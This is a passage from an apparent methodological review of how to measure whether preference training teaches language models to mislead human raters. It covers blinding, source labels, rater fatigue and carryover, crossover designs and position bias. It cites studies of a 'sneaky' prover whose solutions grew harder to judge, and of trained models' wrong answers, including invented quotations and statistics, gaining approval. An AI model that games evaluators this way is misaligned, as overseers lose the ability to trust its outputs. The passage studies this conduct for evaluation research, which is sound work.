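Raters may still work out which model wrote an answer after the models' names are removed. The stock phrases and heavy formatting that preference training can leave behind are one clue, and a polite refusal is another. An answer that rambles away from the question probably came from the model before training. The argument's second premise, that raters did not know which model they were judging, can therefore be false even in a study that concealed every name.

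How recognition affects the ratings depends on what the rater recognizes. Some raters may be able to tell two systems' answers apart without knowing how either was trained. Such a rater may trust a system's next answer less after catching it in two mistakes. A rater who also knows which system had the preference training may expect it to be better, or may guess that the researchers hope it is. A rater who recognizes a product, such as ChatGPT, brings an opinion of that product to the ratings.

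### How recognizable the models are

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots. It identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A similar classifier distinguished the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B from its instruction-tuned version with 96.8% accuracy. That is the result closest to a before-and-after comparison, but different prompts may have made the versions easier to distinguish. In the study's main experiments, pretrained models continued web text while tuned ones answered chat requests.

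Limiting length or formatting didn't hide which model wrote an answer. Across four tuned models, the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when Sun and colleagues asked for short answers, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text. It also stayed above 90% after another model rephrased the answers, so rewriting both models' answers in a common style may not fully restore blinding. Closely related models were harder to tell apart. With four sizes of the same Qwen model, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. An SFT model and the model trained from it with PPO may be similarly hard to distinguish.

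Public voting sites face the same problem. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that a classifier could still distinguish three models by their answers on the live site. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) improved on the accuracy of earlier identification methods by a relative 32% on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, but this rule doesn't exclude votes from people who recognize a model's style.

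These classifiers learned from thousands of labelled answers. Raters get none, but they might notice words that a tuned model overuses. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the pretrained and tuned versions of Llama 3.2-3B continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. The tuned version used "underscore" 125 times per million words, and the pretrained version 4 times. For "nuanced" the rates were 51 and 0.6. Both words are still rare at the tuned model's rates. Only about one 300-word answer in 27 would contain "underscore", so a rater would have to notice many such habits together.

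People who often use language models for writing can recognize AI-generated text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired annotators through Upwork to sort articles into human-written and AI-generated. In the first batch of 60 articles, five annotators who often used language models for writing caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. Four annotators without that experience flagged 56.7% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones. Sensitivity (d′) was about 3.2 for the experienced group and 0.1 for the inexperienced group. The inexperienced group was still quite confident, at 4.03 on a five-point scale.

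Russell and colleagues asked five experienced annotators whether each of 300 articles was written by a human or an AI, and never told them which answers they had got right. The majority vote was wrong once. The annotators relied on words such as "vibrant" and "crucial", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings, and paraphrasing the articles hardly affected their accuracy. Individuals were less reliable than the group. One annotator, who had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the batch that tested Claude's writing. Another caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro.

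That experiment tested whether people can tell AI from human writing, which is a different task from telling two versions of a model apart. *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025) provides a little evidence on the second task. Volunteers compared anonymized answers from fine-tuned models and the official instruction-tuned ones, and consistently picked the fine-tuned models' answers as more human-like. So people can perceive a difference that training has introduced, though nobody asked these volunteers which model had received the training.

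Ouyang and colleagues' labelers worked before ChatGPT existed, but those who supplied the training data could have learned the model's style from ranking its answers. The held-out labelers, who hadn't ranked answers for training, reached much the same verdict, so familiarity from labeling probably contributed little to the result. Raters hired today are more likely to have the experience that made Russell and colleagues' best annotators so accurate.

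Language models that act as judges may be even harder to blind. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked models to identify the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35% of texts from eight other developers. Recognizing the developer doesn't help a judge tell apart two versions of the same company's model, but it could matter a great deal when the two models come from different companies.

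### What a label does to the same text

Recognition matters only if it changes the verdict. To find out whether it does, researchers can show people the same text under different labels.

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) gave crowd workers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a language model. Some workers saw no source labels, some saw true ones, and some saw the labels "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" swapped. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) ran a similar experiment with 556 people and 13 language models as judges. They paired short passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau, who retold one anecdote in many styles, with GPT-4's versions and asked which better matched the intended style. The table shows how often judges chose the AI text.

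| Judges and task | No label | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, rephrased paragraphs | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Crowd workers, news summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Crowd workers, persuasive writing | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |
| People, literary style | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models, literary style | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels shifted the crowd workers' choices by 32 to 37 points. Without labels, the same population could barely tell the texts apart. They misidentified the human text about half the time for rephrasing and persuasion, and 43% of the time for summaries. Evidently, people's beliefs about the source can decide their choice when they see little difference between the texts.

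The shift in the literary experiment was 13.7 points for people and 34.3 for language models. Queneau's fame could explain some of this, since the label named him. But the models shifted by a similar amount when Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

Labels can also affect how people judge bad reasoning, which is closer to approving wrong answers. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants strongly preferred comments labelled as written by a person, with or without AI assistance, and were more susceptible to flawed reasoning in comments with those labels. But the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a study in which people who learned that an AI system had written some advice rated the source as less competent, yet rated the advice itself no lower and were just as willing to use it.

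Less is known about how product names affect human raters. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) swapped the names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on answers, but the judges were those same models. Their ratings of informativeness rose by 8 to 10 points when an answer falsely carried the judge's own name. Human raters have no name of their own among the labels, so the result is a poor guide to how they would react to a brand.

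None of these experiments labelled answers as coming from before or after preference training, and it isn't obvious how raters' beliefs about this would bias their ratings. High expectations of the newer model would exaggerate the gain, but raters tired of chatbot prose may mark down anything that sounds like it. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), annotators tended to prefer human text when they could identify it and machine text when they couldn't.

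Juzek and Ward found a hint of the same reversal. They had people choose between two versions of an abstract, one of which contained more of the words that the tuned Llama favours. People chose that version 52.4% of the time overall, but only 46.6% in pairs where it contained "nuanced". The researchers suggest that the word may have stood out, though they hadn't planned this analysis and want more data. If they are right, raters can turn against a style they would otherwise favour once they notice it, so a comparison in which blinding failed could understate exploitation.

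### How medicine measures blinding

No before-and-after comparison of language models appears to report a test of its own blinding. Medical researchers have methods for this, although *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* notes that most trials don't measure blinding. Trials that do ask participants which treatment they think they received, usually with "don't know" as an option.

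Bang's blinding index summarizes the guesses separately for each arm of a trial, meaning each treatment group:

B = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all participants asked

In a comparison of language models, an arm is the set of answers from one model. Suppose 100 raters each see one answer from the preference-trained model and guess its source. If 60 are correct, 20 are wrong and 20 say "don't know", then B = (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.40. We would expect this result if 40 raters knew the source and the other 60 divided evenly among the three responses.

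The index runs from −1, when every guess is wrong, to 1, when every guess is correct. Random guessing gives 0. One trial of chiropractic treatment, *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, cites 0.30 as the usual upper limit for successful blinding. By this limit, an index of 0.40 would mean that blinding failed. But with 100 independent guesses the standard error is 0.08, so the true value could easily be below 0.30. The uncertainty is larger if each rater makes many guesses, because one rater's guesses tend to be right or wrong together.

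James's index, the older alternative, gives a single value for the whole trial. According to *A New Approach to Assess Blinding for Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Treatment*, it runs from 0 for no blinding to 1 for complete blinding, with 0.5 for random guessing. It counts "don't know" as successful blinding. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* explains that Bang and colleagues objected to this because people may say "don't know" out of caution even when they have a fair idea. If 40 raters guess correctly, none guess wrongly and 60 say "don't know", Bang's index is still 0.40, but James's index would indicate better blinding than in the earlier example.

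Having a value for each arm is useful because it allows a rough estimate of the damage. Let D be the difference in approval, in percentage points, between an answer that raters believe came from the after model and the same answer when they believe it came from the before model. If undecided raters fall halfway between, failed blinding adds

D × (B for the after model + B for the before model) / 2

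to the gap in approval. With D at 10 points and both indices at 0.40, that is 4 points. If raters attribute every answer to the after model, the indices are 1 and −1, and the effect cancels out. In medicine this pattern is called wishful thinking, because patients in both groups like to believe they got the real treatment.

The formula also works for the false positive rate, as long as researchers calculate the indices from wrong answers only. If both indices were 0.40, D would have to be 45 to 60 points to explain the entire 18-to-24-point rise in Wen and colleagues' study, which is more than any shift in the table of label experiments. If every rater always recognized the model, a D of 18 to 24 points would be enough. Without the raters' guesses, nobody can tell whether recognition was a minor or a serious problem for that study.

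An index near zero doesn't guarantee blinding either. If all raters can sort the answers perfectly into two styles, but half of them attribute the wrong style to the preference-trained model, their guesses cancel and both indices are 0. Every rater can still tell the two models apart and treat them differently. To detect this, researchers can also show raters two answers to different questions and ask whether the same model wrote both.

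### When correct guesses come from quality

The main objection to these indices is that people may guess correctly because the treatment worked. A patient whose pain disappears within an hour will suspect that the pill was real. Similarly, a rater who knows that one model is supposed to be better may attribute the better answers to it.

The effect could be large. If raters can't recognize either model's style but always guess that the answer they prefer came from the trained model, then at InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over the SFT model, 73.4% of their guesses would be correct and 26.6% wrong, which gives an index of 0.47. With raters who guess this way, any win rate above 65% would put the index over the 0.30 limit, even if their guesses had not influenced any of their choices.

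People's guesses about who made something do seem to depend partly on whether they like it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzed an online test in which thousands of people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a person or by AI, then named a favourite. Respondents were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after adjusting for the picture and for how often the respondent called pictures human-made in general. The effect was almost the same for pictures that AI had made.

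The researchers found the same pattern in an earlier experiment on poems, where each extra point of rated quality on a seven-point scale was associated with an 11.5 percentage point higher chance that the reader would call the poem human. Readers rated the AI poems higher on average, so using quality to guess the author misled them. In comparisons of language models, a rater who assumes that the trained model gives better answers would guess correctly.

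But liking may not be the whole explanation, because belief also affects liking. Among other readers in the poetry experiment, those told that a named poet had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than those told that an AI program had. Readers who had to guess rated poems they believed to be human-written 0.89 points higher than poems they believed to be AI-written. Chen and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that manipulates either liking or belief can show which causes the other. A high index could therefore mean that raters are biased or that they have merely noticed good work.

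One possible reply is to ask for guesses early, which in a drug trial means before the drug has had time to work. Asking raters about the source before quality isn't enough, because they can form an opinion of an answer while reading it. Chen and colleagues cite Chamberlain and colleagues' experiment on pictures, in which reversing the two questions made no difference. A better test would show raters only the opening words, before there is any reasoning to assess. Sun and colleagues' classifier was right about half the time from the first token alone, so the opening may reveal a good deal about the source. A separate group should make these guesses, since the question could prompt raters to start looking for the source.

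Researchers can also ask raters for their reasons. "It had the usual bullet points" suggests that a rater recognised the style, while "it got the date right" suggests a judgment of quality. But people may not know what swayed them. In the picture test, respondents who said they had mainly looked for small errors, such as malformed hands, still favoured the pictures they liked by 23.4 points when judging which were human. The margin was 23.8 points among those who said they had judged good art to be human.

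To test how raters recognize a model without relying on their own accounts, researchers mix in answers from a decoy, a third model that has the after model's style but is no more accurate than the before model. The decoy could be a model trained only to imitate the after model's answers. If raters attribute the decoy's wrong answers to the after model as often as they do the after model's own, they are probably judging by style. If they attribute the best answers to the after model regardless of style, they are judging by quality. Decoys also make recognition harder, because raters can no longer sort all the answers into two groups.

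The way answers are displayed also affects whether raters can tell the models apart. A rater who sees an answer in plain paragraphs beside one full of headings can tell at once that they come from different systems. Showing one answer at a time makes the contrast less obvious, but raters who judge both models, as Wen and colleagues' did, may still learn to tell them apart. Giving each rater answers from only one model, as in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, removes the contrast. But some raters are stricter than others, so researchers need many more of them to get an equally precise comparison. An experienced chatbot user might also still recognize a familiar style.

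The most direct solution is to tell raters that an answer came from the model before or after training, choosing the label at random whichever model wrote it. Quality can't explain any difference in approval between the labels, because the answers are the same. That difference estimates D, which researchers can combine with guesses from a separate unlabelled group to calculate how much failed blinding could have added. With 500 independent judgments under each label, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points.

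The estimate may not apply exactly to raters who guess the source themselves. An explicit label draws attention to the source, which could make D too large. But raters may not believe that a neatly formatted answer came from an untrained model, which would make D too small. Haverals and Martin gave each participant only one kind of labelling so that nobody would notice the manipulation, and a study of preference training would need the same precaution.

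Even a large effect from recognizing the models would not overturn every result. The biggest shift in the label experiments was 37 points, between two opposite labels. In a side-by-side comparison, a rater who always recognized both models would shift by half of that, about 18.5 points, relative to a rater who recognized neither. Subtracting 18.5 points from InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against the SFT model still leaves it winning about 55% of comparisons.

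## Rater learning, fatigue and carryover between sessions

Raters can change during a study. In a pilot for their experiment on mathematics solutions, Kirchner and colleagues had ten contractors judge solutions from successive rounds of training, in order, over about a month. By the last round the contractors were more practised and perhaps more bored, so a change in their verdicts could have come from the solutions or from the contractors themselves. The researchers suspected learning or fatigue, and they labelled the three graphs that use these data as potentially flawed.

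One of those graphs supports the claim in the paper's abstract that people became less accurate at judging the "sneaky" prover's solutions as training went on. If the contractors were learning to catch errors, the solutions became even harder to judge than the graph suggests. If the contractors were tiring, fatigue could explain some or all of the decline. A second graph shows no significant change over rounds in which the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. Perhaps nothing changed, or perhaps the contractors improved just fast enough to keep up with more deceptive solutions.

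In the main experiment, each contractor judged a random mixture of solutions from different stages of training. Kirchner and colleagues limited each person to four hours of work to prevent learning and fatigue, and didn't tell contractors whether their verdicts were right. They kept about 225 judgments per person. That is enough for people to learn and tire, but the solutions each person judged later no longer all came from later stages of training.

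### How verdicts can shift over time

The argument's fourth premise is that raters apply the same standards to both models. This may not hold if they judge all the answers from before preference training in one session and all those from after it in a later one.

Raters may get better at the task with practice. A rater who finds that one program fails on empty input will try empty input on the next. This learning lowers the false positive rate in the second session, so it hides exploitation.

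Fatigue makes raters check less. A tired rater who accepts answers with little checking will approve more wrong ones, which looks like exploitation. But a rater who starts choosing "unsure" to save effort will approve fewer wrong answers, at least in a study like Wen and colleagues', where "unsure" didn't count as approval.

Raters' standards can also drift, so that they require more or less evidence than before even though their skill and effort haven't changed. In signal detection terms, the criterion shifts while d′ stays the same. The results will then overstate exploitation if raters have become more lenient and understate it if they have become stricter.

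Learning, fatigue and drift would occur whichever model came first, and together they make up the period effect. Carryover depends on what raters saw earlier. If raters first see clumsy mistakes from the model before preference training, the preference-trained model's polished mistakes may look sound to them, which raises the false positive rate. The clumsy mistakes may instead make raters suspicious, which lowers it.

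### A worked crossover

Medical researchers often use a crossover design, in which every patient gets two treatments in turn and half the patients get them in the opposite order. This design also suits studies with raters. The false positive rates in the table are invented.

| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Before model, 40% | After model, 58% |
| Group 2 | After model, 50% | Before model, 48% |

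With group 1 alone, researchers would report an 18-point rise. In group 2, the after model's rate is only 2 points above the before model's. The period effect increases the gap between the models in group 1 and reduces it in group 2, so averaging the two gaps removes it:

difference between models = (18 + 2) / 2 = 10 points

period effect = (18 − 2) / 2 = 8 points

The average is correct only if carryover is the same in both groups. Suppose the after model's polish makes the before model's answers look crude, so that group 2 approves only 44% of the wrong ones in its second session. The gap in group 2 becomes 6 points and the average becomes 12. In general,

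estimate = true difference + (carryover in group 1 − carryover in group 2) / 2

where carryover is the change it causes in a group's second-session rate. Here it is 0 in group 1 and −4 in group 2, which adds 2 points. Equal carryover in both groups would cancel, and researchers would simply mistake it for part of the period effect.

The first sessions alone still give the right answer, 50% − 40% = 10 points, because no rater has seen the other model yet, but they compare different people. Suppose each group has 20 raters, each rater judges 40 wrong answers per session, and raters' personal false positive rates vary with a standard deviation of 12 points. The first-session difference then has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The crossover estimate's standard error is smaller, 1.8 points, because it compares each rater with themselves.

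### Why a break or a test won't settle it

Drug trials often include a washout period, a gap between treatments that lets the first drug leave the body. For raters, a week off will relieve tiredness and may blur the memory of the first model's style, but it is unlikely to undo learning. Someone who has discovered that a model invents quotations will probably still check quotations a month later. Raters can also change during a long break, since they may use other chatbots or take on work with different rules.

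Another approach is to test for carryover first and discard the second session's data if the test finds any. The statistician Stephen Senn, who wrote a textbook on crossover trials, has long objected to this procedure.

Researchers test for carryover by adding each group's two rates and comparing the totals, which are 98 and 94 in the example with carryover. This test is weak because the totals also differ if one group happens to have more lenient raters. With 20 raters in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 8.4 points, so researchers would usually miss a real difference of 4 points.

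Chance differences between the groups also affect the test and the fallback in the same way. Suppose there is no carryover, but group 2 happens to be 7 points more lenient, so its rates are 57% and 55%. The groups' totals are then 98 and 112. That difference is significant at the 10% level, a common threshold for this test, so the researchers discard the second session and report a first-session difference of 17 points. The crossover estimate would have been 10 points, which is correct, because comparing raters with themselves cancels out a group's overall leniency.

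Senn advises settling the question when designing the study. If researchers expect raters to learn more from one model than from the other, they can plan to rely on first-session data and recruit enough raters for that.

### Evidence from other labelling work

No before-and-after comparison of language models appears to have used a crossover design, so estimates of these effects have to come from other studies in which people label text. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analyzed 44,550 labels from 908 people in the United States, who each judged a batch of up to 50 randomly ordered tweets. People were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hate speech than the first, and about 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive.

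Flagging a tweet is a little like flagging an error, so with a similar drift, raters would accept more wrong answers later on. At 0.09 points per item, the rate for offensive language, someone who judged 100 answers from one model and then 100 from the other would be 9 points more lenient on average towards the second. This assumes the drift continues beyond 50 items, which Beck and colleagues couldn't test. They suspect fatigue or boredom but can't confirm it, partly because everyone with the same batch saw the tweets in the same order.

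Verdicts also depend on the item just before. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, fitted models of the form

verdict = β₀ + β₁ × previous verdict + β₂ × expert verdict + noise

to existing sets of labels. If people judged every item on its merits, β₁ would be zero. In one task, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another. After the researchers excluded people who gave every item the same label, β₁ was −0.19 on the logistic scale. A worker who said yes 50% of the time after a "no" would say yes only about 45% of the time after a "yes". When workers decided which of two events came first, the same calculation gives 38%. Perhaps they expected a run of identical answers to end, as gamblers do.

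When workers rated translations from 0 to 100, the effect was reversed, and each score moved towards the previous one. Among reliable workers the effect was small and shrank with practice. Its coefficient, β₁, fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last. But translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. Averaging 15 workers' scores reduced this difference only to 0.12, because all 15 had seen the translations in the same order.

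When people judge search results, the documents they have already seen can push later marks away from the earlier ones or toward them. In 2013 Scholer and colleagues found that assessors who began with many highly relevant documents gave later ones lower marks, while those who had a poor start gave later ones higher marks. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), which looks for the same bias in language models that judge relevance, describes the early documents as setting a threshold. In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation* (2015), Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz had separate groups of assessors judge the same 400 documents either alone or immediately after another document. Assessors tended to repeat their mark after a relevant document, but were less likely to call a document bad after an irrelevant one.

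Shokouhi and colleagues don't think their results contradict Scholer's. A long run of documents may set a person's general expectations, while a single document may only affect what they expect of the next one. The effect of a long run matters more in a comparison with one session per model.

The clearest figure for carryover comes from *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification* (Roegiest and Cormack, 2016). People judged the same documents relevant 54% of the time when the surrounding documents came from random or uncertain cases, and 42% when the researchers had picked the surrounding documents for likely relevance. If the model's answers before preference training are mostly poor, raters who start with them may set a low standard, and more of the trained model's wrong answers will meet it. A 12-point shift would be half to two-thirds of the rises that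 Wen and colleagues reported. Their raters judged randomly assigned answers from both models, so they should have applied much the same standard to each.

### Whether raters learn from practice

Practice doesn't always make people better judges. In *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), university students played a game in which each passage began with human writing and usually switched to a language model's. They saw one sentence at a time and had to say when the switch came. After each round, they learned whether a person or the model had written each sentence.

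Dugan and colleagues studied two groups of students playing a game in which they tried to spot generated text. The control group earned course credit for half an hour of play regardless of score, and their scores didn't improve with the number of rounds (the correlation was −0.06). The other group earned credit based on points and received a detailed guide to the task. Their scores did improve (the correlation was 0.42). Because the groups differed in incentive and instruction, and came from different sections of a course, the researchers can't tell what caused the difference in improvement. In the exit survey, having read the guide was the best predictor of a high score.

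Repetition and feedback aren't necessarily enough for raters to learn. Wen and colleagues never told their raters whether their verdicts on the models' answers were right, which would have slowed learning, but they paid more for correct verdicts and gave some training at the start. Kirchner and colleagues paid the contractors in their main experiment only for completing the work. Learning is therefore a more plausible concern in Wen and colleagues' study, particularly for the programs. If each answer got one verdict, ten raters sharing 500 programs would have checked 50 each, which would take between seven and eight hours.

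### Raters who disagree with themselves

Researchers need to know how much a rater's verdicts vary anyway before they attribute a change to learning or fatigue. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two datasets of human feedback for cases where one person had rated nearly identical material more than once. In the first dataset, PRISM, ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of the 683 pairs they found. The figure was 36% in the second, PluriHarms, where the matched prompts were less alike. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a chatbot's friendly reply, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100.

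A rater has very little to judge in a greeting. Judgments about whether an answer is correct should be more consistent, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But a rater who has three minutes to judge a long article may often be close to guessing.

Random inconsistency makes a real difference between models look smaller. Suppose raters reverse a share e of the verdicts they would have given on a better day. A false positive rate of F then becomes

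F + e(1 − 2F)

If raters record the opposite of their intended choice in 10% of comparisons (e = 10%), true rates of 40% and 58% are measured as 42% and 56%, so an 18-point rise looks like 14 points. These slips push the measured F towards 50%. If tired raters make more of them in the second session, fatigue alone will raise F if it started below 50% and lower it if it started above.

Inconsistent raters may also be more lenient. In PluriHarms, people who were less consistent than the median rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the others did. Fatigue might have a similar effect within one person, but this comparison was between different people, so it is only weak evidence of that.

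Raters may not notice such changes in themselves. For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain their choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as their choice. Participants failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

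Psychologists call this choice blindness. Some participants may have noticed the swaps but trusted the page, and 40% showed some awareness of them. Even so, people who can defend a choice they never made are unreliable judges of whether their own standards have slipped since last week. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices. Asking raters to justify their verdicts could therefore create carryover if the interface ever shows the answer they rejected as the one they chose.

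### Comparing the remedies

Random interleaving means mixing both models' answers and giving each rater a different order. Practice, tiredness and drift then affect both models about equally, and an answer from either model is equally likely to follow a good one. Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for every worker, so that sequence effects become noise instead of a shared bias. When a rater sees few answers, most of one model's answers can still fall at the end by chance. Researchers can prevent this by randomizing in blocks of four, with two answers from each model.

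Side-by-side comparisons further reduce the effect of rater learning and fatigue on the results, because the rater judges both models at the same time, but the position of the answers on the screen then affects the rater's choice.

Interleaving doesn't stop raters from applying what they learn from one model to the other. If they catch the after model inventing a quotation, they may start checking the before model's quotations too. Having a separate group judge each model prevents this. In the crossover example, though, the groups would need about 110 raters each instead of 20 to reach the same standard error, even if each rater judged the same total number of answers.

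When separate groups rate the two models, each group also sees a different mix of answers. Raters who see only the preference-trained model's mostly good answers may become stricter, as Roegiest and Cormack's assessors seem to have done, and the comparison would then understate exploitation. Researchers can reduce this effect by giving both groups the same proportion of correct answers, or by adding the same third model's answers to both sets.

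Anchor items, which are answers that raters see in every session, can be used to measure the drift directly. If raters change how often they approve these answers, the change must come from the raters. In the translation batches that Mathur and colleagues analyzed, the organizers used similar items to identify careless workers. Of every 100 items, 10 were repeats, 10 were deliberately damaged translations and 10 were translations by a human expert.

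For a study of exploitation, the anchors could be wrong answers from a third model. If raters approve 45% of them in the first session and 53% in the second, researchers can subtract 8 points from group 1's 18-point rise. But with 200 independent anchor verdicts per session, that correction has a standard error of 5 points, so it may add more error than it removes. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a small set of repeated items can show whether judgments are stable. A few anchors are better for detecting a change in raters' judgments than for correcting an estimate. Raters may remember exact repeats, so it is safer to use two matched sets and choose at random which set each rater sees first.

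Researchers can also put time into the analysis. Beck and colleagues included a tweet's position in the batch as a term in their regression. For wrong answers from two models, the equivalent is

ln( F / (1 − F) ) = rater + model + b × position

where the rater term allows for personal leniency and b measures the change with each further answer. This works only if raters judged both models at similar times. In Kirchner and colleagues' pilot, each round of training had its own place in the month, so no regression could separate the round from the date.

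### Showing each question only once

Crossover studies need to follow Wen and colleagues' rule that no rater judges the same question twice. Otherwise, the second model's answer would be easier to judge for raters who had already found the relevant passage. Each session should use different questions, and researchers should swap the question sets between raters.

The rule prevents raters from remembering items, but they can still learn a model's habits that recur across questions. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, a rater who failed to find one of the model's invented statistics in the article would have reason to check the next one, even on a different question about a different article. Similarly, a rater who saw programs pass simple tests but fail on unusual input could learn to try unusual input on later programs.

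Suppose raters approve 70% of the preference-trained model's wrong answers among the first ten they see and 50% among the next ten. A study with ten wrong answers per rater would report a false positive rate of 70%, and a study with twenty would report 60%. Both would be correct for the amount of experience their raters had. The first rate is closer to what we would expect from people trying a new chatbot, and the second to what we would expect once they have learned to recognize its misleading answers. Regular users have seen far more answers than either group of raters, but they may rarely find out which ones were wrong.

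Researchers can check for this kind of learning by adding a regression term for how many answers from the same model the rater has already seen, and letting its effect differ between models. If approval of the after model's wrong answers fell but approval of anchors did not, that would suggest that raters had learned the model's habits and not just become stricter. Anchors alone would miss this because they come from a third model. The check needs a lot of data, because even with 100 wrong answers from the after model, split into early and late halves, the difference in approval rates between the halves has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

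## The order in which answers are shown

Raters in a side-by-side comparison may show position bias, which means favouring the answer in one place, such as the left or the top, regardless of its content. This is perhaps because they read the first answer carefully and skim the second, or because the second is fresher in their minds. Position bias acts within a single comparison and doesn't depend on what the rater saw earlier in the session.

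### What randomizing does

Suppose raters simply take the answer in the favoured place in a share q of comparisons. In the rest they judge on the merits, and the preference-trained model wins a share w. If its answer is in the favoured place in a share s of all comparisons, its observed win rate is

(1 − q)w + qs

Researchers usually randomize the order so that s is one half, which gives

(1 − q)w + q/2

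If 20% of choices follow position (q = 0.20) and one model wins 70% of the rest (w = 0.70), its observed win rate is 66%, because the choices that follow position split evenly between the models. Its lead over 50% shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the same model stays ahead.

A fixed order distorts the win rate more. If the after model is always shown in the favoured place, its win rate is 76%, and if it never is, 56%. A model that should win 40% of comparisons would appear to win 52% if it were always shown in the favoured place. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes such a mistake in the first version of its study, which tested an automated evaluator with the preferred reply always first and reported an accuracy of 95.2%. On training pairs in random order, the evaluator's accuracy never rose above 70%.

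If researchers publish the win rate for each order, readers can correct for the dilution. In the example, the after model wins 76% of comparisons from the favoured place and 56% from the other. The difference, 0.20, is q, and dividing 0.56 by 1 − q recovers 0.70.

This works only if everyone who chooses by position favours the same side. Suppose 12% of choices go to the left and 8% to the right regardless of content. The two win rates are then 68% and 64%, and their average is still 66%. The estimate of q would be only 0.04, although position decides 20% of choices. Researchers have to show the same raters some pairs in both orders to detect this.

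### How strongly people favour a place

There is little evidence on how order affects people who rate language model answers. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, had 75 crowd workers judge 15 pairs each, once in each order. On average, workers chose the answer in the position they favoured more, first or second, both times in 20% of pairs. Someone tossing a coin would choose the answer shown first both times in 25% of pairs, and the answer shown second both times in another 25%.

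So these workers showed no strong position bias, but a modest one is possible. If the figure for the other place was 10%, the favoured place received 55% of all choices. Workers may also have remembered some of their earlier choices, which would make them look more consistent.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected preferences from three to five annotators for each pair of responses. Annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%, with no clear preference in the rest. Excluding pairs with no clear preference, they preferred Response 2 in 53%. Position alone would produce this result if q were about 0.07. But stronger models may have written more of the second responses, as the researchers acknowledge. Annotators' separate helpfulness ratings favoured Response 2 by a similar margin, which fits that explanation. However, annotators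 already had both responses when they gave those ratings, so position could have influenced the ratings too.

The largest difference comes from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), in which 369 people each read two AI debaters arguing over who was guilty in a detective story. They identified the culprit 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second.

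This 22-point gap may not be due to order. The debates covered only four stories, and the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story. The true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories in which it spoke first may have been easier. The debates also lasted six turns, which people had to read in sequence, so a first speaker's advantage may not apply to two answers shown side by side.

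These results are too few and too uncertain to give a typical q for human raters, and they differ even on which position people favour.

Some interfaces may encourage position bias by making one choice easier. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,604 votes from programmers who saw two suggested pieces of code, one above the other, while they worked. They pressed tab to accept the top suggestion or shift and tab to accept the bottom one. The median time to vote was seven seconds. Chi and colleagues randomized the order, but *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), which reuses the votes, keeps only those for the bottom suggestion, on the grounds that users may accept the top one without really looking at the other.

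Keeping only votes for the answer in the less favoured place can recover the true win rate. In the earlier example, where users favour the top, the after model wins 56% of the comparisons in which it is shown at the bottom, and the before model wins 24% of those in which it is shown there. The after model therefore gets 56 of every 80 remaining votes, or 70%. However, the method discards 60% of all votes and fails if some users favour the bottom.

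### Model judges are a separate case

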